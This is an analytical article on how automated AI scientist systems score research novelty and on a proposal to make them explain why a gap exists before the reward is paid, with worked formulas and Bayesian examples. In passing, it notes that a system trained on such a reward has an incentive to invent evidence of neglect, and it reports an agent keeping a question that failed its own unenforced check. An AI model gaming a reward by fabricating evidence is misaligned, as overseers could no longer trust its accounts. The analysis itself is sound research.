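# Requiring AI Scientist Systems to Explain Why a Research Gap Exists Before Rewarding Its Novelty

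## How automated research systems find gaps and score novelty

An AI scientist pipeline is a system of language-model agents that carries out several stages of research, such as choosing ideas, running experiments and writing papers. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) trace automated research to the "Robot Scientist" of 2004, which joined hypothesis, experiment and interpretation in one automated loop for yeast genomics. Language models have broadened the scope of these systems, and a current pipeline can start from little more than the name of a research field and end with a finished manuscript.

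A system that starts with so little has to decide what is worth doing, and designers usually base much of that decision on novelty. The system searches a given body of literature for a research gap, meaning a question or combination of ideas on which the search finds no work. The pipeline then gives each idea a novelty score, a number or verdict that rates how far the idea differs from the work the search found. A low score can eliminate an idea before any experiment runs. Developers also cite high scores as evidence that their system is more inventive than a rival's, and some propose using the score as a reward when training models to produce ideas.

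A research gap can exist because nobody has thought of the question, because attempts to answer it failed, because the work is dangerous, or because a rule forbids it. One proposal is to withhold part of the novelty reward until the system explains, with evidence, which of these reasons applies. Following a single idea through an existing system is the easiest way to see what this requirement would have to change.

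### One idea's path through The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist is a pipeline from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and academic partners in Britain and Canada. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) explains that it works only on machine learning, where experiments run entirely on a computer. After a user names a subfield, the model builds an archive of research directions and writes a title, an explanation of why the idea is interesting and a plan of experiments for each.

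Suppose one entry proposes to train a small language model on short sentences first and long ones later. Before any code runs, the system checks the idea against existing work, using the web and Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. The model writes a query, perhaps "sentence length ordering in language model training", and reads the results. If they don't settle the question, it uses them to write another query. The model then declares the idea novel or not novel. The pipeline discards ideas too close to existing literature and sends the rest on to the experiments. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) ran this check separately as a judge of novelty, keeping its default limit of 10 search rounds and including each round's results in the prompt for the next.

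Relying on that one verdict, the system then uses a good deal of computation to write code, explore many variants of the experiment, plot the results and draft a paper. It runs a longer literature search, of 20 rounds, only at the write-up, when it needs citations and a related-work section. If this search finds an earlier paper that would have ruled out the idea, the system has already run the experiments.

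The process can produce passable papers. Yamada and colleagues submitted three manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as agreed beforehand. The team's own reviewers thought that none of the three met the standard of the main conference. The team lists naive or underdeveloped ideas among the system's common failures. A novelty filter does not remove these, because a naive idea may well be one that no paper covers.

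### Turning a literature search into a score

The AI Scientist uses a judge model, a language model that scores another model's output, and most idea-generating systems do something similar. The judge may assess one idea at a time or pick the more novel of two. Some judges rely only on what they learned in training, while others are also given a list of papers. Idea Novelty Checker, a dedicated tool that Sternlicht and colleagues also tested, searches by keyword, title and text snippet, filters and re-ranks the results, and asks for a novelty judgment based on the ten highest-ranked papers.

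Systems can also measure novelty as the distance between an idea and existing papers. Software converts the idea and each paper into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. An idea scores well if the nearest paper is far away or if few papers are nearby. SciMON, an early idea generator that Ding and colleagues describe, retrieves related findings, drafts an idea, and repeatedly revises the draft to move it further from those findings.

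Mixtures of the two methods exist, and one of them comes with its arithmetic fully spelled out. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LigBench*, score ideas from 0 to 5 on four qualities, of which novelty is one. Their program retrieves related papers from Semantic Scholar, computes how similar each is to the idea, and combines the closest match with the average:

weighted similarity = 0.6 × highest similarity + 0.4 × average similarity

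The closest match gets the larger share because a single near-identical paper is enough to spoil a claim to originality, however empty the surroundings. An S-shaped curve then turns similarity into novelty:

similarity-based score = 5 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−12 × (weighted similarity − 0.72))))

At a weighted similarity of 0.72 the curve gives 2.5, the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues chose that point from the similarities they observed in their own collection of about 11,000 conference papers, where the median was 0.71. The number 12 sets how sharply the score falls as similarity rises. Separately, a language model reads the idea and estimates its novelty from 0 to 5, and the last step blends the two:

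final novelty = 0.7 × similarity-based score + 0.3 × model's estimate

If an idea's closest match has a similarity of 0.60 and its neighbours average 0.44, the weighted similarity is 0.536, which the curve converts to a score of about 4.5. If the model's own estimate is 3, the final score is 0.7 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.05.

The 70/30 split has some empirical backing, though the differences are small. Wang and colleagues report that it has a correlation of 0.724 with human judgments of novelty, against 0.698 for similarity alone and 0.651 for the model alone. Their main evidence of human alignment, a comparison with doctoral-level researchers on 100 pairs of ideas, covered overall rating, contribution and soundness but not novelty. When they applied the benchmark to 50 papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2025 conference, the accepted papers averaged 2.63 for novelty and the rejected ones 2.23. This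 difference is in the expected direction, but acceptance depends on much besides originality. They nonetheless recommend the benchmark as a reward signal for training idea generators, which would learn to reproduce any systematic error in the score.

### From "no similar paper found" to "opportunity"

Whichever method a pipeline uses, it relies on the same two inferences, and either can be wrong. The first is that nothing close to the idea exists because the search found nothing close. The second is that doing the work would be a contribution because nobody has done it.

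The first failure is a false gap, where the work exists but the search did not find it. In the invented example, a query about sentence length could easily miss papers that discuss the practice as "curriculum learning", the established name for training on easy material before hard. Suppose the search behind the score of 4.05 returned ten papers and overlooked an eleventh with a similarity of 0.90. Including that paper, with the model's estimate still at 3, would lower the final score to about 2.5, and the idea would go from highly original to middling.

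Even a perfect search covers only what somebody wrote down. Many null results (studies in which researchers did not find the effect they were looking for) are never published, so an idea that has been tried many times without success can look untested.

The last step, from "nobody has done it" to "it would be worth doing", gets the least scrutiny. In the *LigBench* formula, as similarity to existing papers falls towards zero, the similarity-based score approaches 5, and the final score comes to about 3.5 even if the model's estimate is 0. The formula does not account for why similar papers are missing. Neither does the model's estimate, since Wang and colleagues instruct the model to consider whether the idea departs from existing approaches, whether its methods are unconventional and whether it could open new directions. The standard prompt in Sternlicht and colleagues' experiments goes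 further and instructs the judge to ignore feasibility. Excluding feasibility from a novelty score is defensible, because the two are different properties and a score should measure one of them. It becomes a problem when a pipeline treats the novelty score as a measure of opportunity.

Sternlicht and colleagues examined 10 cases from the same experiments in which giving a judge related papers turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one case, the judge had rightly called an idea "a broad composition of known components" without any retrieved papers. After being given a handful of abstracts, it concluded that the idea appeared novel relative to them. Retrieved papers also led to the opposite error. A judge that had agreed with human reviewers that a combination of two concepts was original dismissed it after reading papers that each presented only one of the concepts.

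### How reliable the scores are

Ding and colleagues screened 125 candidate works and coded 24 runnable AI scientist systems from their full papers, recording what each system releases and how others could verify its claims. Code was available for 20 systems (83%). Only 9 (38%) reported any method of checking novelty, and none reported independent validation that its method was reliable.

Ding and colleagues themselves treat the 38% as a rough indication. A second coder, who read only the abstracts of ten of the systems, agreed with the first on the novelty item just 60% of the time. The 24 systems also include software-engineering agents, paper reviewers and a materials-science platform, which nobody would expect to check novelty. Of the ten runnable systems that the coding table marks as generating ideas, seven report an automated literature check. Novelty checks are therefore common among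 the systems where they matter, but Ding and colleagues found no tests of those checks, which is more telling than the 38%.

Sternlicht and colleagues did some of that testing. They took ideas of known novelty from the public reviews of ICLR 2026. The novel set holds 154 accepted submissions from the top tenth of their subject areas, each with a majority of reviewers praising its originality and none disputing it. They compared these with 145 rejected submissions from the bottom tenth, with the reviewers' opinions reversed. A separate comparison used 154 ideas that an older model, claude-sonnet-4-5, wrote in a single pass, given only the name of a research area. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI served as judges. The researchers varied one thing at a time, such as the wording of the prompt, access to related papers or the amount of reasoning, and combined several calls per verdict to reduce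 random variation.

These cases should be easy, since the two sets of human papers come from opposite ends of the conference. When the six models judged them one at a time under the standard prompt, they scored between 61 and 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, which averages performance on the novel and not-novel ideas.

A larger problem is that the verdicts depend heavily on the prompt's wording. The judge was asked which of two ideas was novel, either with or without a sentence saying that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one novel and the other not. On pairs of one human and one generated idea, removing that sentence cut the accuracy of gpt-5.4, an OpenAI model, by 52.6 percentage points and changed 55.8% of its verdicts. Ties explain little of the drop, because accuracy still falls 49 points, from 94.8% to 45.8%, when a tie counts as half right.

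Sternlicht and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts are not equivalent, and the first one does reveal that exactly one idea is novel. But a developer might reasonably choose either wording for the same job. With ties again counted as half, gpt-5.4 scored 62.7% on a third version, which kept the reviewers and asked which idea they had judged *more* novel. Readers cannot tell from a published novelty score which of these wordings produced it.

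Testing judges on human papers also doesn't establish which one is safe to use. When the sentence about reviewers was removed, claude-opus-4-6, an Anthropic model, shifted by 21 points on pairs of human-written ideas, while gpt-5.4 shifted by only about 7. But gpt-5.4 was the more erratic of the two when the pairs included generated ideas. Because a pipeline has to score generated ideas, validating judges on published papers can lead to choosing the wrong one.

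The labels on the generated ideas are the weakest part of this design. The experimenters assumed that each generated idea was less novel than the human idea paired with it, but had no reviews to confirm this. They had one computer science professor examine 30 pairs blind, including 25 on which their strongest judge had contradicted the assumption. The professor preferred the human idea every time. A single expert's judgment is weak evidence for the accuracy figures, but the instability does not depend on the labels, because if two prompts yield opposite verdicts on the same pair, at least one verdict is wrong.

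Better search did not reliably improve accuracy. Supplying related abstracts raised it by at most 16 points, and only for some models. Sternlicht and colleagues then built a judge on gpt-5.6-sol, a newer and stronger model than the other six, and let it search for papers without limit. It scored 78, which was 11 points below claude-opus-4-6 with five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. The purpose-built checkers did worse. Idea Novelty Checker and its makers' implementation of The AI Scientist's search loop both trailed the cheapest plain prompt by 8 to 29 points in every comparison, and cost up to 32 times as much.

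All these ideas came from machine learning, so the figures are weak evidence about chemistry or biology, where a pipeline may search the literature less well. Within machine learning, they cast doubt on many published comparisons. When Sternlicht and colleagues had judges compare the ideas of a stronger and a weaker model from the same family, changing only the prompt reversed between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average. It moved the stronger model's share of wins by as much as 29 points, more than enough to create or erase a claimed advance in novelty. Any rule that adjusts a novelty score according to why a gap exists would be adjusting a score that is this sensitive to the prompt.

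## What the proposal asks for and where it comes from

A gap-provenance check would come between the novelty score and the pipeline's use of it. The system would have to produce a gap account, which gives its reason why the gap is open and the evidence for that reason. The check would withhold or reduce the novelty reward until a person or another program had assessed the account.

A literature search found no published system that runs such a check from start to finish. This apparent research gap could itself be false. But several groups have described the problem or built part of a remedy, and their work suggests a five-step procedure. The procedure as a whole is a reconstruction, and no test results support it.

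1. The pipeline searches the literature and detects a gap, as it does now, but keeps its queries and results so that others can inspect them.
2. The system names the reason, or reasons, why the gap is open.
3. The system attaches evidence that a third party can look up, such as a report of a failed attempt or the text of a regulation.
4. A person, a program or a judge model assesses the account. The assessor has to establish that the evidence is real and that it favours the stated reason over the alternatives.
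5. The pipeline releases the novelty reward, reduces it or withholds it.

The check would apply to the earlier idea of training a small language model on short sentences before long ones. The AI Scientist would have to explain why nobody had tried something so simple, and a serious attempt would probably turn up the phrase "curriculum learning" and the papers on it. The idea would then fail before any experiment ran. The system would not find a correct reason for the gap, because the gap does not exist, but having to look for one would make it search a second time with better-aimed queries.

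The last step is difficult because a well-supported account of why a gap exists can be a reason not to pursue the research. If any supported account releases the reward, a system could prove that a law forbids its proposed experiment and still receive the full reward for proposing it. A workable check therefore needs a standard of evidence and a separate policy on how much to reward each reason once the evidence meets that standard.

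### A gate, a discount or a referral

The strictest version is a gate, under which an idea without an acceptable explanation of why the gap exists earns no novelty reward, however high its novelty score. Somebody would have to set a pass mark, and when a verdict changes with the prompt's wording, the entire reward would depend on that wording. Some pipelines also lack a verdict for a gate to act on. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) lists Robin, AI-Researcher and VirSci as systems that select among candidate ideas without judging the novelty of each one.

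A graded discount reduces the reward more when the account is weaker. An error in a borderline case then removes only a little of the reward instead of all of it, and the method suits systems that rank ideas. But a high enough novelty score can outweigh the discount, so an idea with a poor account may still score higher than a less original idea with a good one.

The check can also refer the idea, along with the explanation for the gap, to a person. Referral makes most sense where a mistake would be serious, as with dangerous or forbidden work. It is impractical during training, when a developer who uses novelty as a reward may need to score many thousands of ideas. The reviewer also needs to know the field, since a machine-learning engineer would struggle to judge why virologists have not run an experiment.

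A developer could combine the three by blocking ideas that come with no explanation, discounting those with thin explanations, and referring to a person any whose explanation involves danger or a ban. But referral would then depend on the system's own explanation. If the system says that researchers just overlooked a dangerous gap, no person sees the idea. Referral therefore needs a separate trigger, such as a screen by subject area.

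### The four reasons and what they leave out

The proposal distinguishes four reasons why a research gap may exist. The responses in the last column are one reasonable policy, but the search found no published system that implements them as a set.

| Reason | The gap is open because | Response to a well-supported account |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | no one able to do the work has considered or pursued it | Release the reward |
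| Difficulty | attempts failed, or people judged the work infeasible | Ask what has changed since then |
| Hazard | people who could do the work held back for fear of the harm it might cause | Refer the idea to a person before any work starts |
| Prohibition | a law, a funding rule or a professional rule forbids the work | Find out whether the rule covers this project, and stop if it does |

A research gap can exist for several reasons at once. Legislators may ban work because it is hazardous, and the ban can also hide the work's difficulty, since nobody learns that an experiment fails if nobody may run it. The reasons can also change over time. A few early failures may discourage a field, and the gap then persists because younger researchers never consider the question. A form that allows only one reason would therefore produce accounts that are true but incomplete. This matters because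 a system can correctly report that a funding ban has ended without showing that the work is safe.

The list also omits at least three cases. One is the false gap, where the research already exists. It leaves nothing to explain, so the check has to rule it out before considering reasons. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes how students at Lehigh University learn to do this by hand. They sort gaps into six types, such as gaps in method or in the populations studied, and learn what evidence would show that each type of gap is real and not the result of an incomplete search. The course's catalogue of AI errors includes false gap claims.

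Other gaps are real but not worth filling. Probably nobody has published a study of whether language models learn better from documents with an even number of words. No obstacle prevents such a study and no able person has pursued it, so the gap fits the definition of "neglect" and would earn the full reward. A correct explanation of why a question is open does not establish that anyone should answer it, so a pipeline needs a separate judgment of value. Gogovi warns students that many gaps are genuine but unimportant, and that AI tools are especially prone to asserting a gap's importance without support. This is one instructor's judgment, and the course's published survey results concern students' confidence rather than their accuracy in finding gaps.

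The third omission is work that has only just become possible. If a study needs a dataset released last month, difficulty explains why nobody did it before then. Attributing the gap to neglect now would be misleading, because researchers have had only four weeks to fill it. Such gaps may be among the most useful for a pipeline to find, and explanations for them are unusually easy to check because datasets and tools have release dates.

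A practical check would also have to accept "cannot tell" as an answer. Otherwise, a system that finds no evidence of why a gap exists must still choose a reason, and designers will be tempted to treat the lack of a visible obstacle as proof that researchers neglected the question.

### Who has stated the problem

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) give one of the clearest statements of the problem in *The Alien Space of Science*. They search for combinations of concepts that fit together but have low availability, meaning that existing researchers are unlikely to propose them given their past work. In their ethics statement, they acknowledge that availability cannot distinguish combinations nobody has thought of from those the community avoids for ethical or safety reasons. They add that in dual-use fields, where the same knowledge can help or harm, a search for low availability could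 turn up exactly the combinations that researchers avoid.

They respond by applying the method only to literatures where recombining published ideas carries little risk, which for now means papers on language models. They also recommend screening the outputs before release, and say that any extension to dual-use fields requires a dedicated safety analysis. These precautions are sensible, but the system still cannot determine why a gap is open.

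Artiles and colleagues make a more specific suggestion about difficulty: an explicit tractability critique after a language model has written out each idea and before the system ranks them. They point out that publications omit failed attempts, and that an infeasible proposal currently fails only during automated experiments, after the system has spent computation on it. The critique would cover the computation required, the availability of data and known hardness results, which are proofs that a problem is hard to solve efficiently. It would catch work that cannot be done with the resources at hand, but could easily miss work that several groups have tried without success and never published.

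The usual scoring instructions don't include the question of why a research gap exists. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated research ideas, scores a problem's novelty from 1, for a problem that earlier work has posed and largely solved, to 5, for a formulation that opens an entirely new research area. It gives credit for finding an "unexplored bottleneck", but its checks on problem novelty don't cover why the bottleneck remained unexplored. A rubric in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) awards up to 3 points for engaging a gap in the background material, with the full 3 for a substantive and central gap, regardless of why the gap exists.

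The novelty instruction in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) is closer in form to what the proposal requires. The judge model must return a "grounded rationale" with its score, and a vague idea does not earn a high score merely because nothing resembles it. But the rationale justifies the score rather than explaining why the gap exists, and the judge is instructed to ignore feasibility. Adding a line for the gap's cause would be a small change to such a prompt, but most of the effort would go into assessing the model's answer.

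### Requiring support around a gap

*Knowledge Manifold Optimization for Scientific Discovery* (Obayashi, Kawagoe and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a search that does not reward emptiness alone. The search places papers on a two-dimensional map where similar papers lie close together, then looks for Supported Knowledge Gaps, places with few or no papers but enough published work nearby to support a hypothesis. Each location receives four scores: how strongly different research areas meet there, how quickly the subject matter changes around it, how novel it is, and how much support the surrounding papers provide.

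Obayashi and colleagues give credit for novelty only within a band of distances, whereas *LigBench* rewards ever greater distance. They rank all locations by distance to the nearest paper and give no credit to the closest 20%. Credit then rises until the 60th percentile, stays at its maximum until the 85th, and falls to zero by the 98th. On their map of 99 aerodynamics papers, a location 0.12 units from its nearest paper scores 1, the maximum. The score drops to about 0.48 at 0.17 units and to 0 at 0.21.

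They calculate support as follows, after rescaling each part to run from 0 to 1:

support = 0.40 × breadth + 0.30 × closeness + 0.30 × balance

Breadth depends on the effective number of papers that contribute to a location. Each paper has a weight, the weights add to 1, and the effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Ten papers with equal weights give an effective number of 10. If one paper has 91% of the weight and nine others have 1% each, the effective number is about 1.2. Closeness is high when the fifth-nearest paper is near the location, and balance is high when the three most influential papers do not dominate.

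The search then drops any location if another does at least as well on all four scores and better on at least one. Of 441 grid locations, 19 passed this test, and the team removed three that had no credit for novelty, leaving 16. For comparison, the team also picked the 16 locations farthest from any paper. All of them lay on the edge of the map, and their average support was 0.086, compared with 0.828 for the supported gaps. Excluding the edge from the comparison raised the lower average to only 0.309.

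Part of that contrast is built in, because the search maximizes support, among other things. The comparison does show how readily a search for distance alone ends up where there is nothing in the literature to build on. It cannot show that the supported gaps lead to better research, and it does not rule out false gaps. The 99 papers were those among 150 recommendations that the team could download and that were not review articles. Distances on the map matched the original textual distances only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.613. Obayashi and colleagues say that a candidate needs an external literature search and expert evaluation before anyone treats it as new.

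The larger limitation for a gap-provenance check is that a support score does not show why a gap exists. A dangerous experiment in a busy field could score well because many papers surround it, and so could an experiment that several laboratories tried and quietly abandoned. A support score could usefully remove empty speculation before the system writes its account of the gap, but it cannot replace that account.

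### Questioning the question before choosing it

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) comes closest to a working gap account, but it covers only one reason for a gap, which is one of those missing from the list of four. It gives a coding agent written instructions for choosing its own topic. The agent lists at least six technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later and confirms each with a source. It works out what each technology newly allows people to do, then looks for fields outside computer science where someone could not make a judgment without that capability. A question found this way comes with a reason why it is still open: nobody could answer it until recently.

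The agent then applies six checks to each candidate:

- whether the study would be possible without the new capability;
- whether anyone has already applied the technology, or an existing method, to the same problem;
- whether the main result follows from definitions or from how the data are produced;
- whether public data can confirm the AI judgments involved;
- whether the agent can actually use the technology or its published outputs;
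- which decision would change, and in which direction, for each possible answer.

To catch technology used as decoration, Fujimura introduced the check on whether the study needs the new capability. This check also tests the implied explanation for the gap, because if the study was possible all along, the arrival of the technology does not explain why nobody did it. The search for earlier applications guards against false gaps, and the check on decisions helps remove questions not worth answering. But the procedure has no separate check for past failures, and its safety check comes only after the agent has selected a question.

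Before selecting a question, the agent sends its top five to a different model for criticism. The critic receives the questions, outlines of the methods and the closest earlier work, but not the agent's scores or preferred question, so it cannot copy the agent's ranking. The agent must verify any earlier work the critic cites and record why it accepts or rejects each point. This procedure is a cheap example of how a second system might assess explanations of why a gap exists, since each critique costs about two US dollars.

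However, the checks and scores are the agent's own judgments, and Fujimura states that "nothing enforces them". In one of the five reported runs, the agent recorded that its mathematical question could have been studied before 2024 but kept the question. Across the five runs, the critic raised 119 points, and the agent adopted 89 at least in part. The critique never changed which question the agent chose, but some of these points improved the studies considerably. In a study of Swiss crops, for example, the agent switched its reference data from a classified map to farmers' own declarations, because calibration and testing against the same map would both have shared its errors.

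The agent may have already chosen well each time, or a critic whose advice is optional may rarely change the agent's preferred choice. Five runs without a comparison group can't show which explanation is right. They also don't suggest that the procedure makes research especially original, since two outside AI reviewers gave the final papers average novelty scores of 3.0 and 2.2 out of 5. A gap-provenance check would add a consequence that this procedure lacks, because an idea would lose some or all of its reward if the explanation of its gap failed assessment.

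### Human precedents

Medical researchers had a formal method for recording why research gaps exist well before language models could write papers. A systematic review gathers and weighs the studies on a question, and usually ends by discussing what remains unknown. In 2011, Robinson, Saldanha and McKoy at Johns Hopkins University published a framework for making that discussion systematic. According to NCCMT's *Frameworks for Determining Research Gaps During Systematic Reviews*, a summary from a public-health methods centre at McMaster University, reviewers using the framework choose the most important reason or reasons they can't reach a conclusion, and describe the gap by population, intervention, comparison, outcome and setting.

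The framework offers four reasons why existing evidence falls short: the information is insufficient or imprecise, it is biased, it is inconsistent or of unknown consistency, or it is not the right information. A gap account, however, has to explain why nobody has produced better evidence. Suppose that no trial of a drug has included pregnant women. A reviewer could record that the trials do not provide the right information. A gap account would also have to establish whether investigators never considered such a trial, failed to recruit enough participants, feared harming the fetus or faced a rule against it. Robinson's reviewers can usually identify the shortcoming from the studies they are reviewing, but explaining why it hasn't been fixed requires knowledge of people's decisions, which the studies may not record.

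In *Framework for Determining Research Gaps During Systematic Review*, Robinson, Akinyede and colleagues (2013) applied the framework to 50 existing reviews and identified about 600 gaps. They also collected feedback from seven specialist review centres that had used it in eight projects. The evaluation showed a need for clearer rules on when to treat several comparisons as one gap or many, how much detail to record, and how to apply the framework to a finished review. The team revised the instructions but left the balance of costs and benefits to future research. An AI scientist system would face the same difficulties, and if it were rewarded for each gap, it could gain by splitting one into several. The difficulty with finished reviews is also a reason to have the system explain each gap during the search, while the evidence is at hand.

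The general principle is older still. It comes from a passage in the English writer G.K. Chesterton's 1929 book *The Thing*, which the Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down* reproduces. A reformer sees no use for a fence on a road and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer refuses permission until the first can explain what the fence is for. People now call this argument Chesterton's fence, and the proposed check has the same structure. Whoever wants to proceed must first explain the obstacle, and even a good explanation doesn't guarantee permission.

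The analogy is weaker than it first appears, because research gaps arise without anyone creating them. Chesterton's argument, quoted in *On Chesterton's Fence* (Muehlenberg, 2022), is that fences do not grow by themselves, so somebody must have had a reason for building this one. The 273 concepts that Artiles and colleagues extracted from 16,068 papers allow more than 3.3 million combinations of three, and most of the unused ones are presumably unused because there are far more combinations than researchers.

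Chesterton's argument therefore applies fully to gaps caused by hazard or prohibition, where people decided to stay out or to keep others out. It applies partly to gaps caused by difficulty, where people tried and stopped, or judged the work infeasible. It barely applies to gaps caused by neglect, and a check that treated every gap as deliberate would penalize the overlooked ideas that novelty scores are meant to find. A more selective rule would require a stronger explanation where there are signs of a decision, such as a regulation, a public moratorium or a line of research that stops abruptly.

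## How a novelty discount would be calculated

A graded discount needs a number for every idea. The following model is an illustration, not a published algorithm, and its inputs are invented. It multiplies the raw novelty score by the share of the reward that the gap deserves, averaged over the possible reasons for the gap:

discounted score = raw novelty × sum over reasons of (probability of the reason × weight of the reason)

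Suppose the weights are 1 for neglect, 0.4 for difficulty, and 0 for hazard and prohibition. An idea with a raw novelty of 9 out of 10 would keep all 9 points if the gap were certainly due to neglect, 3.6 if it were certainly due to difficulty, and none if it were certainly due to hazard or prohibition. The four probabilities add to 1 on the assumption that the check has already ruled out a false gap and that each gap has one main reason.

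### Inferring a reason from silence

The system can learn something about why a research gap exists from the number of groups that could have pursued the idea, even before it looks up any regulation or failed attempt. If many groups could have pursued the idea and none did, it is less likely to be easy, safe and legal.

Suppose that k groups could do the work, and that each would have tried an unobstructed idea with probability p. If the groups decide independently, the chance that none of them would have tried it is (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1, that chance is 81% for two groups but only 12% for twenty.

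Now suppose that, before anyone checks the literature, there is a 0.60 probability that nothing stands in the way of an idea. The probability is 0.30 that difficulty blocks it, 0.06 that hazard does and 0.04 that a prohibition does. Assume also that each of these three obstacles makes silence certain. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies each starting probability by the chance of silence under that reason and divides by the total. For two groups:

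probability of neglect = (0.60 × 0.81) / (0.60 × 0.81 + 0.40 × 1) = 0.486 / 0.886 = 0.55

| | Before checking | Silence from 2 groups | Silence from 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect (at first, "nothing stands in the way") | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Difficulty | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Hazard | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Prohibition | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Hazard and prohibition together | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
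| Discounted score, from a raw score of 9 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 3.7 |

The same idea therefore loses about a third of its reward in a field with two groups and well over half in a field with twenty.

This reasoning conflicts with the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, shows that the saying is false whenever the missing evidence would have been more likely if the hypothesis were true. A lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is some evidence that no bear came. But the inference fails if nobody looked for tracks, or if a friend in the cabin always covers them up. Likewise, a pipeline's inference from a lack of papers fails if its query was badly worded or if laboratories don't publish their null results.

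Stephens also notes that the argument does not show how strong the evidence is. That depends on how surprising the silence is. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017), a psychology paper, distinguishes between concluding that an event is possible but has not happened yet and concluding that it never happens. Its Bayesian analysis predicts that an absence should count for more when it is less expected. In the example, neglect corresponds to "not yet", and it is a much less plausible explanation when twenty groups are silent than when two are.

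However, silence cannot be used to tell one obstacle from another. Difficulty, hazard and prohibition each make silence certain in this model, so their probabilities stay in the ratio 30 to 6 to 4 no matter how many groups are silent. As the number of silent groups grows, the probabilities approach 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, and the score falls no lower than 2.7.

Only the evidence in the gap account can distinguish between the obstacles. Suppose the system finds a statement from leading researchers that they avoided the experiment for fear of misuse, and that such a statement is 20 times as likely if hazard is the reason for the gap as under the other reasons. In the field of twenty groups, the probability of hazard rises from 0.13 to 0.74 and the score drops from 3.7 to 1.1. Evidence 10 times as likely under neglect as under the other reasons would raise the score to 6.8, which gives a system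 trained on this reward an incentive to find or invent signs of neglect.

### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The independence assumption is the least realistic. *Collaborative Principle Evolution via Evidence Transfer for Scientific Discovery* (2026) uses the same multiplication to bound the chance that several parallel branches of an automated search have all failed to make a discovery. Each branch has its own minimum success rate, and each further round multiplies the bound by another chance of failure. The theorem assumes that branches succeed independently, given what has happened so far. A designer can try to make branches independent within one search, but competing laboratories read the same papers, apply to the same funders and train each other's students.

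Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, gives a reason to expect such dependence. He observes that discoveries seem to become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn their attention to a problem. If shared attention leads several groups to the same discovery at once, they can also all miss a discovery because none of them is paying attention to the problem.

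Suppose that half of all unobstructed ideas fall in a blind spot shared by the whole field, where p is zero, and that p is 0.1 for the rest. After silence from twenty groups, the probability of neglect is now 0.46 instead of 0.15, and the score is 5.6 instead of 3.7. Adding more groups barely changes the probability, because they have the same blind spot. The simple model would therefore penalize ideas that the whole field has overlooked.

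The value of p, the chance that any one group tries an unobstructed idea, matters as much. With twenty groups and a p of 2%, the probability of neglect is 0.50 and the score is 5.9. If p is 30%, neglect is almost impossible and the score falls to 2.7.

Historical records of duplicate discoveries offer a rough guide to realistic values. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews this evidence, including a 1922 list of nearly 150 cases. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), Clancy tentatively estimates the rate of simultaneous discovery in science at 2–3%, and the chance that somebody reinvents a given invention within the next decade at perhaps 8%. These figures describe the combined chance that anyone else makes the same discovery or invention, so they correspond to 1 − (1 − p)^k, not p. At 3%, silence would reduce the probability of neglect only from 0.60 to 0.59, and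 at 8% to 0.58.

If those rates applied to research gaps, a lack of published work on a typical idea would provide almost no evidence about it. The rates probably understate the chance that others would have tried, since rivals often stop working on a result once they see it in print. They also cover only ideas that somebody did discover. Still, they suggest that a pipeline should not assume a high p by default. It would need to estimate p for each idea, perhaps using availability.

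The groups are hard to count because a database can list laboratories that publish on a subject, but not which of them have the equipment, money and skill for a particular experiment. The period also matters, since a gap that opened last month provides almost no evidence. If p is the chance that a group makes an attempt in one year, two groups that stay silent for ten years provide as much evidence as twenty groups that stay silent for one.

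The obstacle can also reduce k. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) discusses harmful acts that any one of several actors can carry out alone. It notes that some people lack the capacity for such an act because they judged it a bad idea and stopped developing that capacity. Similarly, a long-standing fear or ban could leave only two groups able to do a piece of research. The model would then treat their silence as weak evidence and assign neglect a probability of 0.55, even though the small number of groups was itself a sign of the obstacle.

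It is also too strong to assume that obstacles make silence certain, because researchers do publish some failures. If half of all difficult ideas leave a published trace of a failed attempt, silence is less likely when an idea is difficult, so it is stronger evidence for the other reasons. With twenty groups, the combined probability of hazard and prohibition rises from 0.21 to 0.31. The score stays at 3.7 because the probability of neglect also rises, which offsets the change. A developer who looked only at the score would miss the increased chance that the idea is hazardous or prohibited.

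The weights are a matter of judgment. With twenty silent groups, a difficulty weight of 0.1 gives a score of 2.0, while a weight of 0.8 gives 6.0. Setting the weight to the estimated chance that the obstacle has since disappeared would make the choice less arbitrary. A problem that went unsolved in 2015 for lack of computing power would then get a higher weight than one proven to have no efficient solution.

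### What competitors learn from each other's silence

The economists Akcigit and Liu (2013) study a closely related inference in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*. They model two firms that start on a risky line of research, which may lead to a valuable product or a dead end. Each can switch to a safe line with a smaller but certain payoff. Successes become public through patents or publications, but a firm that finds a dead end keeps it private and moves to the safe line while its rival keeps wasting effort on the risky one.

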